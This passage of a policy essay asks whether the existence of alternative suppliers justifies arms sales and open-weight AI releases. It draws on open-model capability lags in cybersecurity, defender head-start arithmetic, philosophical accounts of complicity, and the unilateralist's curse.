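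But the Chinese drones were not always adequate substitutes. In 2019 Jordan put its Chinese CH-4s up for sale, and a US inspector general reported that Iraq had more than ten CH-4s but only one was fully operational. Because the US held back, some buyers got worse drones rather than none. But in 2020 the Trump administration relaxed its reading of the missile agreement to make drone exports easier.

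The evidence on embargoes is less direct. Jennifer Erickson's statistical study of embargoes between 1981 and 2004 found that, on average, they restrained the governments that had agreed to them. The study measures suppliers' compliance, so it doesn't show whether buyers found other sellers. In 2023 the Stimson Center called for quantitative research on what recipients do after a supplier cuts them off. Until there is more of that research, a government that justifies a sale by saying someone else would supply the buyer should have to name the likely seller, the delivery date and the quality of the substitute. It should also consider the price, because a buyer that pays more for a substitute, as Russia did for controlled goods from China, has less money for other things.

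### How far open-weight models lag

For AI models, researchers can measure how long a substitute takes to appear. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a common index. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

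Open models seem to lag closed ones by longer in hacking than in general ability. For general ability, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. For hacking, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity index compiled by Epoch AI. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

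*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had reported a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and used different tasks, so comparing its figures with Epoch AI's doesn't show that the gap has since widened. AISI also found the open models cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the older closed models it roughly matched, so attackers who waited for the open model could run more attacks for the same money.

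These lags indicate roughly how much time a leading laboratory gains by keeping its weights private, but they don't apply to every developer. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index (337 to 323). On that measure, withholding Ergo would not have delayed misusers. Most legitimate users could have downloaded Kimi too, so Ergo would mainly have benefited people who had a reason to avoid Chinese models or whose work suited Ergo better.

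### What a few months are worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards. Suppose a new hacking tool would let attackers do 100 units of harm in its first month, and defenders who have the tool remove a tenth of the original weaknesses each month. If both sides get it at once, monthly harm falls from 100 units to 90, then 80, and totals 550 over ten months. If defenders get it six months earlier, attackers start at 40 units a month and do 100 in total. The delay prevents 450 units of harm, even though attackers end up with the same tool.

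The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do with the time. If they do nothing, the delay only postpones the 550 units of harm. If they work steadily but need five years instead of ten months, a six-month head start prevents 575 of 3,050 units. That is slightly more harm prevented than in the ten-month case but a much smaller share of the total, so slow defenders benefit from a delay but still need other protection.

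Finding weaknesses protects users only once they receive the fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore show attackers where the weakness is while most users remain exposed. Delivering updates faster would make any delay in openly releasing a model more valuable.

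Delay also hurts defenders who depend on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a technology company can adopt a new defence much faster than a hospital. The best use of a delay might therefore be to give the slowest organisations to adapt early access to closed models and help in using them.

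Some observers doubt that the delay achieved much. When Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that such abilities could have severe consequences if they spread. Lambert claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight from the start, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it.

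The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done, because defenders had several months in between to prepare. If they used that time well, little would have happened when GLM-5.3 arrived. A better test would be to count how many of the weaknesses GLM-5.3 can exploit were fixed between April and its release.

### Replaceable suppliers and complicity

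If another supplier would certainly and immediately provide an identical capability, refusing does nothing for the victims, but supplying it could still be wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with young children, who can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

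George has a better excuse than most suppliers because his replacement would do more harm. But that excuse holds only if George does the job badly or slowly. His colleague advises him to hide his opposition, and *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) treats the case as a dilemma about sabotage and duplicity. An arms exporter or AI developer has the same excuse only if it supplies on stricter terms than its rivals would, for instance with closer monitoring.

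In 1975 Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One reply is what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who urged people not to help spread lies even if the lies would prevail anyway. Glover was wary of making this principle absolute, because a person could then refuse to take part even when refusing would lead to terrible harm to others. Williams also didn't think that integrity should always take priority. In another of his examples, captors will kill 20 prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other 19, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

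Christensen argues that a state which arms an oppressive regime becomes complicit in its crimes. The weapons equip the regime's security forces for violence and strengthen the regime against domestic opponents and foreign governments that might intervene. The sale also shows the regime that others will cooperate with it whatever it does. The state has still contributed in these ways even if another seller would have done the same. Similarly, a getaway driver takes part in a robbery even if the gang could have quickly found another driver.

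But complicity depends on what the supplier knows. A government that sells to a police force with a record of torture knowingly helps torturers. A developer who releases a model that one user in 1,000 will misuse is more like someone who sells kitchen knives. The moral objection to supplying because "someone else will" is therefore strongest when there is good evidence against the recipient, and much weaker when the recipients are anonymous.

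A supplier can keep the two issues separate by first working out what refusal would achieve. Suppose a buyer will certainly do 400 units of harm if supplied, has a 95 per cent chance of finding another seller, and offers a deal worth 30 units to the supplier. Refusing prevents 20 units of expected harm, which is less than the deal is worth, so the consequences alone favour selling. Someone who would give up 50 units to avoid knowingly arming a murderer will still refuse. The same person would sell if the other seller, like George's replacement, were worse and would cause 100 units more harm.

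Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, returns to what he calls the inconsequence argument, that a sale can be permissible because it leaves the victims no worse off. Some governments might adopt a policy of selling only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* replies that the victims could still reasonably see such a sale as an insult, because it gives their oppressors the means to oppress them. This explains how a sale could wrong people without injuring them further. But most victims would surely accept an insult to avoid being tortured, so the insult can't justify a refusal that makes their situation much worse.

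### When every supplier expects the others to supply

An argument that works for one supplier can produce a bad result when every supplier uses it. Suppose that offering a capability does 400 units of net harm, whether one supplier offers it or ten, and that each supplier gains 10 units from its own sales. A supplier who is sure that another will offer it adds no harm by supplying too. One who isn't sure risks causing 400 units of harm for a gain of 10, so it should supply only if the chance that another will is above 97.5 per cent.

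That is a demanding standard for a single rival, but several rivals together can easily meet it. If each of nine rivals independently has a 35 per cent chance of supplying, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. All ten suppliers can then go ahead for the same reason and cause a net loss of 300 units, even if each would have refused had it known that the others would refuse too.

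Available capabilities ratchet up when several suppliers repeat this reasoning, each treating the others' latest releases as its baseline. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by pointing to existing Chinese open models, and other developers could cite gpt-oss in the same way. Each comparison may be accurate, but nobody has to decide whether the total increase is acceptable.

A government can sometimes lower the baseline by closing off the alternative supply, and American rules on foreign availability sometimes require it to try. This can't be done once a model's weights are public. A developer that keeps its own baseline fixed avoids helping to push the baseline up for others, but if its rivals don't do the same, it will drop out while the total risk keeps rising.

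A conditional pledge would deal with this better. Each supplier would promise to withhold a capability as long as certain others did, and they would give up little if they all prefer that nobody supplies it. Such a pledge is fairly easy to check for open weights, since a developer can't publish them secretly. But the pledge wouldn't bind a supplier that wants the capability to spread, and an agreement between competitors to withhold a product could break competition law unless a government approved it. Still, Christensen is right that a supplier that refuses might persuade others, and that it loses that chance when it sells.

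### The unilateralist's curse

Too much supply can also result when suppliers do not imitate each other. Suppose that publishing a method would do more harm than good, and that ten laboratories can each publish it. All ten care only about the common good, but each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance that all ten withhold the method is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to 88 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

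The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes first tends to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives a historical example that may or may not have been a mistake. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which every government that knew it had kept secret, and published it in the belief that ending the secrecy would do more good than harm.

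The existence of other potential suppliers can be a reason for restraint. If nine laboratories could have published a method and chose not to, they may have seen a danger that the tenth has missed. But the existence of other suppliers can also be a reason to supply, if one of them will do so anyway. To decide which reason applies, a supplier has to know why the others have not yet acted. If they considered publishing and decided it was too dangerous, the tenth laboratory should reconsider. If they are about to publish, its refusal may achieve little.

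Other suppliers' inaction is often hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, keep their best models' weights private partly to make money from them, so this is only weak evidence of how dangerous they think publication would be. Even so, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that suppliers who learn from one another's inaction will suffer less from the unilateralist's curse than Bostrom and colleagues' simplest model implies.

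### Remedies and their critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which suppliers in this position become less willing to act alone until the excess supply disappears. They suggest three ways to do this.

The suppliers can pool their evidence and discuss it. This is the best remedy when it works, because it may correct the mistake itself. But discussion takes time, the suppliers may not know of one another, and sharing the details of a dangerous method can be the step they are deciding whether to take.

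Each supplier can instead raise its own standard. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the typical error in a supplier's estimate of the benefit is 1 unit. A supplier acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two potential suppliers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Suppliers don't need to communicate to follow this rule, but few could estimate the benefit precisely enough to apply it.

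Finally, suppliers can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a regulator or a majority vote. If the ten laboratories in the example agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. If publication were actually beneficial and each laboratory had a 10 per cent chance of missing this, the vote would wrongly block it about 0.16 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the laboratories make independent errors. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, the vote would repeat the test's mistake.

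Requiring unanimity would go too far, because a single overcautious laboratory could block a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. A unanimity rule can also prevent useful restrictions. The F-35 partners needed consensus to keep parts out of Israeli jets, so one partner's objection was enough to keep the supply going.

The main objection to conformity is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by defying those around them, and argues that society already discourages dissent too much. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that universal conformity might not have had a net positive effect in the past. It makes an exception for areas that need particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology, but doubts that well-meaning individuals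 cause much of the danger there. Commercial suppliers probably cause more of it, and their interest in selling makes them more likely than altruists to underestimate the risk.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such checks. Armstrong thinks future AI will belong to all three groups.

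The malaria drug example suggests that a laboratory can safely act on its own judgement more often when it offers a hosted model to a few testers, because it can withdraw access if those who held back turn out to be right. It can't recall published weights, so before publishing them it has much more reason to find out why nobody else has done so.
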